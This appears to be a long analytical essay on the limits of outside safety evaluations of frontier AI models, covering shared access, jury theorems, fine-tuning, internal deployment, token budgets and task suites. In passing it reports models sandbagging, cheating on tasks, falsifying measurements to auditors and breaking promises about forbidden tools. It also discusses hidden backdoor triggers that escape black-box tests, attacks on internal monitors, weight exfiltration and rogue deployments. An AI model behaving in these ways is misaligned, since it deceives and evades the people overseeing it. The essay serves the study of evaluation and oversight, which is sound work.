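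Agreement does reduce individual error. In the example with 60% access, a single evaluator misses 24 dangerous models it could have caught, while three evaluators together miss about one. The benefit is larger when evaluators are careless or inexperienced. If d, the chance that an evaluator catches a danger its access lets it see, were 0.3 instead of 0.8, one report of no danger would leave a 17% chance that the model is dangerous, and three would leave 13%.

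### The same result for juries

Dietrich and List (2002) found a general version of this limit in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. Condorcet's classical jury theorem assumes that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the jurors' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List keep the first assumption but have all the jurors rely on the same body of evidence, so the jurors differ only in how they interpret it.

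"A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence" proves that as a jury grows, its majority verdict approaches the best possible interpretation of the shared evidence. The chance that the majority is right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, adding jurors who see the same evidence will not correct the error.

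For evaluators, the body of evidence is everything the model could show through the shared access. That evidence is misleading for the 40% of dangerous models that look safe through this access, so the evaluators together can catch at most 60% of dangerous models. The comparison with jurors isn't perfect, because evaluators choose their own questions, while jurors hear the same witnesses. But Dietrich and List allow each juror to take in only part of the evidence, as long as all the parts come from the same pool.

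In the version published in 2004, they add that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A government that sets a standard of proof for AI models could face the same problem. If it required a model's chance of being dangerous to be below 5% before release, no number of reassuring reports from evaluators with 60% access would meet that standard, while two would be enough with 95% access.

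Large groups still have some value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* separates the claim that larger groups are more reliable from the claim that huge groups are infallible, and rejects the second as untenable. In the worked example, each additional evaluator reduces the risk a little, but the reduction soon becomes too small to matter.

Readers can also convert dependent reports into an equivalent number of independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) did this for numerical estimates with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and found that the equivalent number is smaller. If all the estimates are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation, r, the average of n estimates is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 independent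 ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

In the worked example, with 60% access, three reassuring reports reduce the odds of danger as much as 1.4 independent reports would, and an unlimited number would still be equivalent to only about 1.4. With 95% access, three reports are equivalent to two independent ones.

### Why one alarm can outweigh many reassurances

Shared access limits don't weaken a finding of danger in the same way. An evaluator who gets a model to carry out a dangerous task has shown that the model can do it and that the access was good enough to reveal it. Under the assumptions of the worked example, one such finding raises the chance of danger to 100%, however many other evaluators missed it.

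Readers should therefore not count evaluators' reports as votes. If four evaluators report not finding a capability and a fifth demonstrates it, the demonstration still shows that the model has it.

This assumes that there are no false alarms. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is nothing for it to find, either because the model is safe or because the access hides the danger. With 60% access, an alarm from one evaluator raises the chance of danger from 20% to 71%. If two other evaluators report nothing, the chance falls to 17%, lower than before any testing, because at least one of them would probably have noticed a real danger that this access could reveal.

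An alarm is strong evidence only if someone checks it. Evaluators can usually check an alarm about a capability, because a success leaves a transcript. Another tester can read it, confirm that the model solved the task without cheating, and rerun the task. A failure also leaves a transcript, but it shows only that one attempt didn't work. Charnock and colleagues note that more time and context also reduce false alarms, since evaluators can repeat their tests and are less likely to overstate a risk. If a contract prevents an evaluator from publishing the details of a success, outsiders lose much of what makes an alarm stronger evidence than a reassurance.

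### Access that works some of the time

The worked example treats access as all-or-nothing, which is unrealistic. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, went well beyond a customer's but was still black-box. With this kind of access, a danger may be hard but not impossible to find.

We can change the example to allow for this by giving each evaluator a 10% chance, instead of none, of finding the danger in 80 of the 200 dangerous models. The chance for the other 120 is still 80%. One reassuring report then leaves a 10.7% chance that the model is dangerous, three leave 6.9% and ten leave 3.4%. The risk now keeps falling as reports are added, so the objection does defeat the claim that further reports eventually become worthless. But three reports are still much weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, when they would leave only 2.7%. Even ten reports don't get the risk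 that low, and as few as two or three outside evaluators may test a given release.

The discount would disappear if the access were equally good for every dangerous model. Suppose each evaluator independently had a 48% chance of finding the danger in any dangerous model. One report would leave the same 11.5% as in the original example, but three would leave 3.4%, exactly the figure a reader gets by treating the reports as independent. Agreement would then count in full, even though access is poor and all the evaluators share the same limits.

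So a shared limit does not weaken agreement merely because it is shared. It has to hide the same models from everyone. If q is an evaluator's chance of finding the danger, and q is the same for all evaluators but varies from one dangerous model to another, then a dangerous model gets past n of them with probability

E[(1 − q)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[q])ⁿ

where E stands for the average over dangerous models. The right-hand side is the figure for independent reports. With two or more reports, the two sides are equal only if q doesn't vary, and the more it varies, the more a reader will overestimate the value of agreement.

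Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint by a single author, describes a mild and a severe case. He considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except when an input contains a trigger. Triggers make up a small share ε of test inputs but a larger share of inputs in real use. The chance that m random test queries all miss the trigger is

(1 − ε)ᵐ

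If one test input in 1,000 contains the trigger, a tester needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with 1,000 queries would miss it 37% of the time, but three evaluators with 1,000 each would all miss it only 5% of the time. A query limit is one shared limit that more evaluators can overcome, provided they don't all use the same queries.

In the severe case, a trigger is the solution to a mathematical puzzle that only someone with a secret key can solve. Srivastava proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a tester with realistic computing power but no key cannot tell whether the model is safe noticeably better than by guessing. More queries or more evaluators would not help. The proof shows that such a model could exist, but not that any developer has built one. For ordinary models, the severe case is best treated as the extreme end of a range.

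Srivastava also calculates how many samples an evaluator would need with access to the model's internals. He assumes that the evaluator has inputs from real use and a probe (a tool that reads the activations) that detects the trigger better than chance. The first assumption matters because every input in real use contains the trigger in his cryptographic example, so a black-box tester with a handful of those inputs would see the unsafe behaviour too. His results therefore support telling evaluators how people will use a model as much as they support showing them its internals.

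Access also varies between evaluators, and the differences are growing. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees, while SecureBio conducts narrower reviews at the lowest of three tiers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements giving four evaluators, including METR and Apollo, access to internal resources such as checkpoints, source code and training data. When evaluators have different blind spots, a single value of *a* no longer describes them all, and a second reassuring report can rule out some of the dangers that the first evaluator could not have found.

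## The case that testing through the API measures the right risk

The argument about shared limits rests on comparing evaluators' scores with what a motivated attacker could achieve with plenty of fine-tuning and computing power. Defenders of API testing can answer that closed-weight models don't face such an attacker, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. A criminal who wants help breaking into a computer system has to send the model text and read its replies, as an evaluator does, so a capability that nobody can elicit through the API can't be misused through it either.

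In the earlier example, the model's true capability was 80 and the danger level was 75. Shared limits took 15 points off every evaluator's score, and the best evaluator scored the model at 63. Attackers who use the same interface lose the same 15 points, so even a perfectly skilled attacker reaches only 65, which is below the danger level and two points above the best evaluator's score. The only error left is each evaluator's own shortfall, which adding evaluators reduces. If this argument is right, agreement among evaluators is good evidence of what attackers can achieve.

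Evaluators with a helpful-only model may also have an advantage over the attacker, who faces refusal training and filters. If those safeguards lower the attacker's score by a further 20 points, to 45, a score of 63 overstates the danger.

METR accepts part of this argument in a post from January 2025. It compares testing before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, and says the approach makes sense for AI if most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption. It agrees that such tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a model's API. But it objects that a company can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally.

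Defenders can add that a developer doesn't have to foresee every future technique. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how a developer can divide a changing situation into fixed periods and rerun its tests as prompting and scaffolding improve. As long as the software is secure on the developer's servers, the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond.

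Access to a model can end quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted it on 12 June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards), and that users worldwide regained access on 1 July, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. At least one developer also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had tested a rapid, full rollback of a model within the previous 12 months.

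Withdrawing a model stops further use of it, but an attacker who has already copied instructions for making a weapon keeps them. The Fable 5 case also shows that a model can go on sale with a serious gap in its safeguards. So retesting works better against attackers who need the model for a long time than against those who need only one good answer.

### What people can do and what the model might do

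Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit on how badly a model could score in a particular setting on some measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors it inserts into a company's code each month. To find the limit, the evaluator replaces the people or the model it distrusts with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, and measures what the stand-in achieves.

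The post separates two purposes of elicitation, which use similar techniques:

- Human-bounding elicitation limits what people could do with the model. A team of testers stands in for the users and tries to get dangerous work out of it.
- Generalization-bounding elicitation limits what the model itself might do if something it encounters in use sets off dangerous behaviour. The stand-in is a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could.

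The argument about matching the attacker's access applies to human attackers. Redwood Research considers this the easier problem, at least while the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because it involves comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use a model, and is probably more skilled. The team can also read any better prompting methods that are published.

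The bound holds only if testers are at least as skilled, numerous and patient as the users they stand in for. They must also test the version the developer deploys, with safeguards no stronger than the ones users will face.

Customers of a popular product can find dangers that evaluators miss because they make far more attempts. METR warns in its guidelines on elicitation that even when nobody can steal or fine-tune a model, it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. Suppose one serious attempt in 10,000 gets a dangerous result, and attempts are independent. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts will miss the danger 90% of the time, and five such evaluators will all miss it 61% of the time. Customers who make 100,000 attempts between them will almost certainly find it.

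Better access can make up for a small number of attempts. If removing the safeguards raises the chance of success to one in 100, a single evaluator making 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. This is a strong reason to give evaluators a helpful-only model even when they only want to know what customers could do.

Patience is harder to match, because evaluators usually have days or weeks, while a determined group could work on a released model for months. METR's guidelines suggest a way to check whether a test has gone far enough. The evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and a separate team then tries to do so. If a second evaluator tries hard to beat the first one's score and fails, that is good evidence that customers will struggle to beat it too. METR had not tried the full method when it published the guidelines,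 and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

The version can also change after testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google reported making very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. Different customers may also get different safeguards. While the public had Fable 5, Anthropic supplied trusted organisations with Claude Mythos, the version of the model without safeguards. A test of Fable 5 with its safeguards on would not show the limit of what someone at one of those organisations could do.

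Bounding what the model itself might do is harder. An evaluator who can prompt a helpful-only model but not fine-tune it needs an argument with several steps:

1. List the reasons the model might underperform in the test. It might sandbag, still avoid harmful tasks despite its training, or imitate a human when another strategy would work better.
2. Argue that helpful-only training removed most of these habits. A general aversion to harm would probably have shown up during that training, and the developer could have corrected it.
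3. Argue that any remaining habits are unlikely. Sandbagging is the difficult case, because a model could save it for the few tests that matter most, and training would then rarely correct it.

An outside evaluator has to take much of the second step on trust, since the developer carried out the training.

A developer can instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, but the post describes how this can also fail. Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only when the task is to collude with other AI systems, and that task is one of the five used for testing, the training may never correct the sandbagging.

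When Redwood Research published the post, its author did not think models could sandbag in such a targeted way. If that is right, prompting a helpful-only model would be enough, but later evidence makes it less safe to assume. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

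### Six threats and the access they involve

The value of an API test depends on who or what might cause the harm. The table assumes capable evaluators who can use a helpful-only version of the model but cannot fine-tune it.

| Threat | Access involved | Do API tests bound the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The released model, with safeguards on | Yes, if evaluators tested the released version or a close match |
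| Organised attacker with months | The same interface, with more time, accounts and expertise | Partly; evaluators may match the skill but rarely the time |
| Customer with a fine-tuning service | Further training on the customer's own examples, while the weights stay with the developer | No, unless evaluators can use the same service |
| Employee | Possibly unreleased models, helpful-only versions, fine-tuning and the weights | No, except for uses of a version that evaluators have tested |
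| Thief of the weights | A full copy, with unlimited fine-tuning and no filters | No |
| Model acting unprompted inside the company | The tools, code and data that staff give it | Partly for what it is able to do; poorly for what it will choose to do |

The case for testing through the API is strongest for an organised attacker, because such an attacker has the same kind of access as an ordinary user. The attacker must first get through safeguards that the evaluators could switch off. Every attempt also passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. This argument is persuasive for a long hacking campaign, which needs many exchanges with the model, but less so for an attacker who spreads a few innocent-looking questions over several accounts.

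A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model without having its weights. A customer might teach the model the company's style of writing, but could also remove its refusals or train it to do a dangerous task. Defenders of API testing can reply that the developer can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and delete it if necessary. The developer could also give evaluators the same fine-tuning service, so that they would have the same access as an attacker who uses it, but no pre-release test on record has included this.

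People disagree about how much the lack of fine-tuning matters. The 2026 post *Model access for third-parties* argues that it should not greatly hinder outsiders who want to use a model for their own research, because the company will already have trained the model well for similar tasks. A commenter replies that outsiders who want to study the model itself need fine-tuning and access to its internals much more. Evaluators mostly want to study the model. The commenter also expects companies to build fine-tuning interfaces that are safe even when hostile people use them, because companies will want to depend less on trust in their own staff.

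Staff may be able to use a model that no evaluator has seen, with fewer safeguards and better tools. Defenders of API testing can point out that a company knows who its employees are and can limit what each of them may do. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), two developers said they restrict staff use of helpful-only models to a limited time and a legitimate research need. Such controls can stop a junior researcher acting alone, but they do less to constrain the people who run the company. METR argued in a 2025 post that society probably doesn't want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems.

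If a model's weights are stolen, none of the limits that make API testing relevant still apply. The thief can fine-tune the model for as long as the computing budget lasts, and the developer can't withdraw it. METR points out that taking a model off a public API ends the risk from customers but not the risk of theft, which lasts as long as the weights exist. Redwood Research adds that a developer probably can't assemble a group that could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which could keep improving a model whose weights were public.

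Defenders of API testing reply that preventing theft is the job of security staff, and that testing a model can't stop it from being stolen. That is reasonable, but how much a company should spend on security depends on what a stolen model could do. In the example above, a company that relies on the evaluators' best score will protect its weights as though a thief could get only 63 points from the model, when a thief who fine-tuned it could get 80.

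When the concern is a model acting unprompted, defenders of API testing can reply that the model can't do what it isn't capable of, whatever its tendencies. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities more than its alignment because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. API tests can also directly examine how a model behaves. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, although it deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. These findings are useful, but they come from simulated situations. Inside a company, the model has real tools and colleagues, and it may start work before the evaluators have finished.

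### Use inside the company before release

Outside tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly among its own staff, according to OpenAI's survey answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The institute defines broad deployment as access for many teams for normal use, as opposed to access for the teams developing or testing a model. The answer gives no dates, so staff may have begun using GPT-5 widely before the outside tests started or during them.

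Outside evaluators may share results only days before a model's release. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, according to the chronology compiled by miclchen. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The results came in time to influence the release, but not any earlier decision to give the model to staff.

Other developers report a different order. xAI said that outside tests of Grok-4 finished before broad internal deployment. Z.ai said the same of its outside tests for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), scheming and cyber attack.

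The order matters because staff use these models to build AI systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development. A misaligned or compromised model in this position could manipulate safety research, hide weaknesses in code or poison the next model's training data. An outside test just before release might find the problem, but it would not undo damage already done to the next model.

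METR's list of possible internal harms also includes a model copying its own weights off the company's hardware and recruiting human supporters. METR notes that some of these risks could arise during training, before even a small team has started using the model normally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones and find problems only after something fails. The paper calls this speculative because outsiders know so little about how companies use their models.

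OpenAI said in the 2025 survey that its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires additional safeguards during development if a model has reached "Critical" capability or OpenAI forecasts that it will. OpenAI said at the time that it had no model at that level, so it could give GPT-5 to staff before outside tests ended without breaking its own rules. Another developer said it had no formal risk requirements for internal use, and a third said it took the same care with internal and external deployment.

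By the 2026 survey, OpenAI saw more risk in internal use. It wrote that a model with high cyber capability, the ability to work alone for long periods and a tendency to sabotage research could plausibly succeed in sabotaging it. But OpenAI again answered that outside tests had finished after broad internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use begins. METR had made a similar recommendation to all developers in January 2025.

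Defenders of current practice reply that someone at the company has to run a model before anyone can test it, and that staff may find faults outside evaluators would miss in a week of testing. That justifies access for a small development team, but it doesn't explain why many teams need the model for everyday work before the tests are complete.

Evaluators can also use one model's results to judge the next. In its report on GPT-5, METR assessed whether further development of the model could become dangerous, because some of the threats it studies could occur before a release. METR called this a first step and would prefer developers to make such assessments before or during training. The method works as long as capabilities grow at roughly the expected rate, so it is weakest when they jump unexpectedly, which is also when an early warning would be most useful.

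The strongest reply is that companies monitor what their models do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a monitoring system covers all its standard internal deployments of coding agents. The monitor, an advanced reasoning model, reads the agent's full history, including its chain of thought and tool use, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intentions or company policy. OpenAI's monitoring caught the GPT-5.6 Sol incidents that the company shared with METR. A working monitor can limit harm even from a model that no outsider has tested.

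But then the monitor needs testing too, and API access to the model isn't enough for that. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring and securing AI agents, and Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who had only questioned the model could not have found them.

METR went further in a pilot exercise that began in February 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. The exercise shows that outsiders can examine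 internal use without waiting for a release. It also required information about the companies' operations that METR would not have learned from a model's replies.

Regulators may not know when to ask for such an exercise. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem, in which regulators need information about internal systems to oversee them but can get it only through oversight. A release at least tells outsiders that a model exists. *Model access for third-parties* put the chance at perhaps 10% that Mythos-level models would be the last generation companies deploy widely. If companies kept later models for themselves and a few partners, the most capable systems would never undergo tests that depend on a public release.

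## The case that tests and effort set the ceiling, not access

Critics and defenders of API testing mostly argue about what developers let evaluators do. A third view is that evaluators don't fully use the access they already have, because their tasks are too short, they allow the model too few tokens, they run it in simple agent software, and they have too few staff to do much more. On this view, access to the weights would not fix these problems. Evaluators may still share a limit, but more funding could remove much of it.

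### What larger budgets reveal

A language model can keep working on a problem for as long as someone pays for the tokens it uses. Researchers call the computing power spent this way inference compute, to distinguish it from the compute used in training. An evaluator has to stop the model at some point, so a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and seven benchmarks. They ran the same six models with the same scaffold on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which test cyber skills, they reused AISI's earlier results on ten models.

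They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, by their account 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, the model could also keep working after submitting an answer and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of these attempts, the scaffold told the model how its answer had scored, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

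The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the study's limit, with the spread across models. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | Mostly the newer ones |
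| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | One or two of six, depending on feedback |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | Three of six |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | None |
| Capture-the-flag (71 hacking tasks) | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
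| The Last Ones (one long simulated cyber attack) | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench show the same small gain for different reasons. Testers already give models up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so the study's budget was less than double the usual maximum. On HealthBench, the study raised the budget more than 600-fold, but performance barely improved.

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Gains also varied widely between models, so adding 12 points to a new model's score would not be a reliable standard correction.

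### How to read the curve

McFadyen and colleagues plot the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used, on a scale where each equal step is a tenfold increase. If the curve has gone flat by the right-hand edge, more tokens would probably add little under the same set-up. If it is still rising, the last score is only a lower bound. They judge this by the slope over the final doubling of the budget:

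slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The formula divides the gain from one doubling by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, to get the gain a tenfold increase would bring at the same rate. For example, if a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase. The study counts a curve as flat when the slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On the capture-the-flag tasks, where the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, all ten models had slopes above 1. AISI had therefore not found the limit of their hacking ability, even at 50 million tokens per attempt.

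Flat curves can also be misleading. On The Last Ones, the curves for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview flattened before the limit. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had completed all the steps it could, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

A curve may also be flat for only one way of using the tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget across ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On a pass-or-fail version of HealthBench, the benchmark with the flattest curve, it rose from 50% to 78%. This helps users mainly if they can tell which of the ten answers is right.

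Evaluators who use the same token budget share a cap on the performance they can measure. Suppose a model would solve 40% of a benchmark with 1 million tokens and 52% with 10 million. If five evaluators follow the usual limit of 1 million, all will report about 40%. Their agreement is good evidence of what the model does with 1 million tokens, but they all miss the additional 12 points. The evaluators created this gap by copying the same default, not because the developer restricted them, and a sixth evaluator could expose it by paying for more tokens. Readers therefore learn more from one evaluator who publishes results across a range of budgets than from five who publish results at the same budget.

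The cap also tends to hide more of what newer models can do. Of the six models tested on FrontierMath, the two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who keeps the same budget from year to year may underestimate how fast models are improving.

Some features of the study raise its scores. It gives credit for any correct answer, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. Telling the model whether its answers were right also raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. Such feedback is realistic for cyber tasks, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but someone with a chemistry question may have no way to check the answer. McFadyen and colleagues also used one general scaffold and did not tune it to any benchmark, which lowers the scores, and they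 regard their results as a conservative lower bound.

None of the gains required the evaluator to fine-tune a model or look inside it, which supports the view that evaluators miss capabilities they could find with the access they already have. But the study didn't compare larger budgets with fine-tuning, so it can't show whether small budgets or the lack of fine-tuning hides more capability.

### Tasks that are too short

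More tokens don't help if the test has no tasks hard enough to use them on. METR has run into this problem in measuring time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
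4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

To find the crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, so a changed verdict on one of them moves the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

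The choice of statistical method also matters more once an AI model passes most of the suite. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated time-horizon estimates more for recent AI models than for older ones. The correction lowered some recent results by up to 20%.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem worse by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. The table adds confidence intervals to the three estimates that METR made of the model's time horizon:

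| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the suite's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Having a copy of the weights would not have given METR more long tasks or settled how to count cheating attempts. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so better-written tasks might reduce cheating.

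METR published new results for public models on 20 November 2026. In the full title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

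These accounts are second-hand, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, METR went from having no reliable measurements above 16 hours to having one of around 40 hours by writing longer tasks for models that were already public. That would strongly support the view that tests set the ceiling, at least for this kind of work.

Longer tests can still give the wrong answer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test suites overstate what models can do in messier real work because they favour tasks a computer can mark. He relies partly on OpenAI's data about its own staff. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. If the tasks were alike, a model that completes half of all week-long tasks should complete far more than 46% of four-hour ones.

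METR's older tasks probably aren't like a researcher's work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher depends on colleagues, unfinished code and knowledge nobody has written down. Naam's objection still matters for agreement among evaluators, because if they all prefer tasks that a computer can mark, they share an error that makes models look more capable than they are.

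### Agent software and staff

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same Astra model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a custom version. The custom version let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the standard version deletes it after every move so that models from different companies can compete on equal terms.

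An evaluator therefore has to choose between comparing models fairly and finding the most one model can do. Evaluators who all used the standard software would agree on about 63%, 37 points below what Astra can achieve.

Custom software takes staff time, which evaluators lack. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day. In practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check runs in which the model may have cheated. METR doesn't promise to test every important model. Its methodology page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

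Human probing is even more limited. AISI wrote in 2024 that when experts question a model, they usually test each scenario only once.

AI systems can't yet do much to ease the shortage of people who write tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations as part of its November update, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

Computing costs are easier to estimate. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of $60 for AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, which allow up to 50 million tokens. If that limit applies to each attempt, five attempts at all 71 tasks would cost at most $21,300 per model. OpenAI says that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at list prices, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, which is about the maximum cost of the full set of tests.

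### Settings that reports leave out

Readers often can't tell how much effort lies behind a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, system cards, leaderboards and blog posts that report results on their seven benchmarks. Of these, 42 did not state a token budget, 34 did not state the number of attempts per task, and 57 did not state a turn limit. AISI's 2024 reports on o1 and on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also left out all six settings the study looked for.

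Academic papers also often leave out details of how they tested a model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts they examined gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning mode was on. These papers mostly test released models in fields such as medicine and law, so they can't show how often evaluators leave out such details when they test a model before release.

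Agreement between evaluators is hard to interpret when they don't report their test settings. Two matching scores are fairly strong evidence if one evaluator allowed 1 million tokens and the other 50 million, because the larger budget evidently added little. They are much weaker evidence if both allowed 1 million. Publishing the token budget, the number of attempts and the scaffold would take an evaluator almost no effort and would usually reveal none of the developer's secrets.

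### Where effort depends on access

The main objection to this view is that evaluators can't spend money on an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. The full set of capture-the-flag tests could use 17.75 billion tokens (71 tasks, five attempts each, 50 million tokens per attempt). With a quota of 1 million tokens a minute, that would take more than 12 days of continuous running. Attempts that succeed stop early, so the real total would be lower, but Apollo had only three days with Astra. An evaluator with a large grant would face the same quota and deadline as one with a small grant.

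More time is harder for an evaluator to get than more tokens. An evaluator can run hundreds of attempts in parallel, but the steps within one long attempt have to happen in order. A simulated attack that takes a model four days won't fit into a three-day test, however much the evaluator spends.

Agent software can also depend on the developer. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the custom ARC-AGI-3 software as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. Evaluators can write their own agent software, but if a model's interface doesn't let the model keep its reasoning between steps, only the developer can change that.

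Money also doesn't let evaluators test a model that the developer keeps to itself. Anthropic's internal models show progress speeding up, but as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looks only at the company's public models could argue that the pace has barely changed, apart from a jump at Mythos.

The data on internal models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other evaluators can't check that evidence, however well funded they are.

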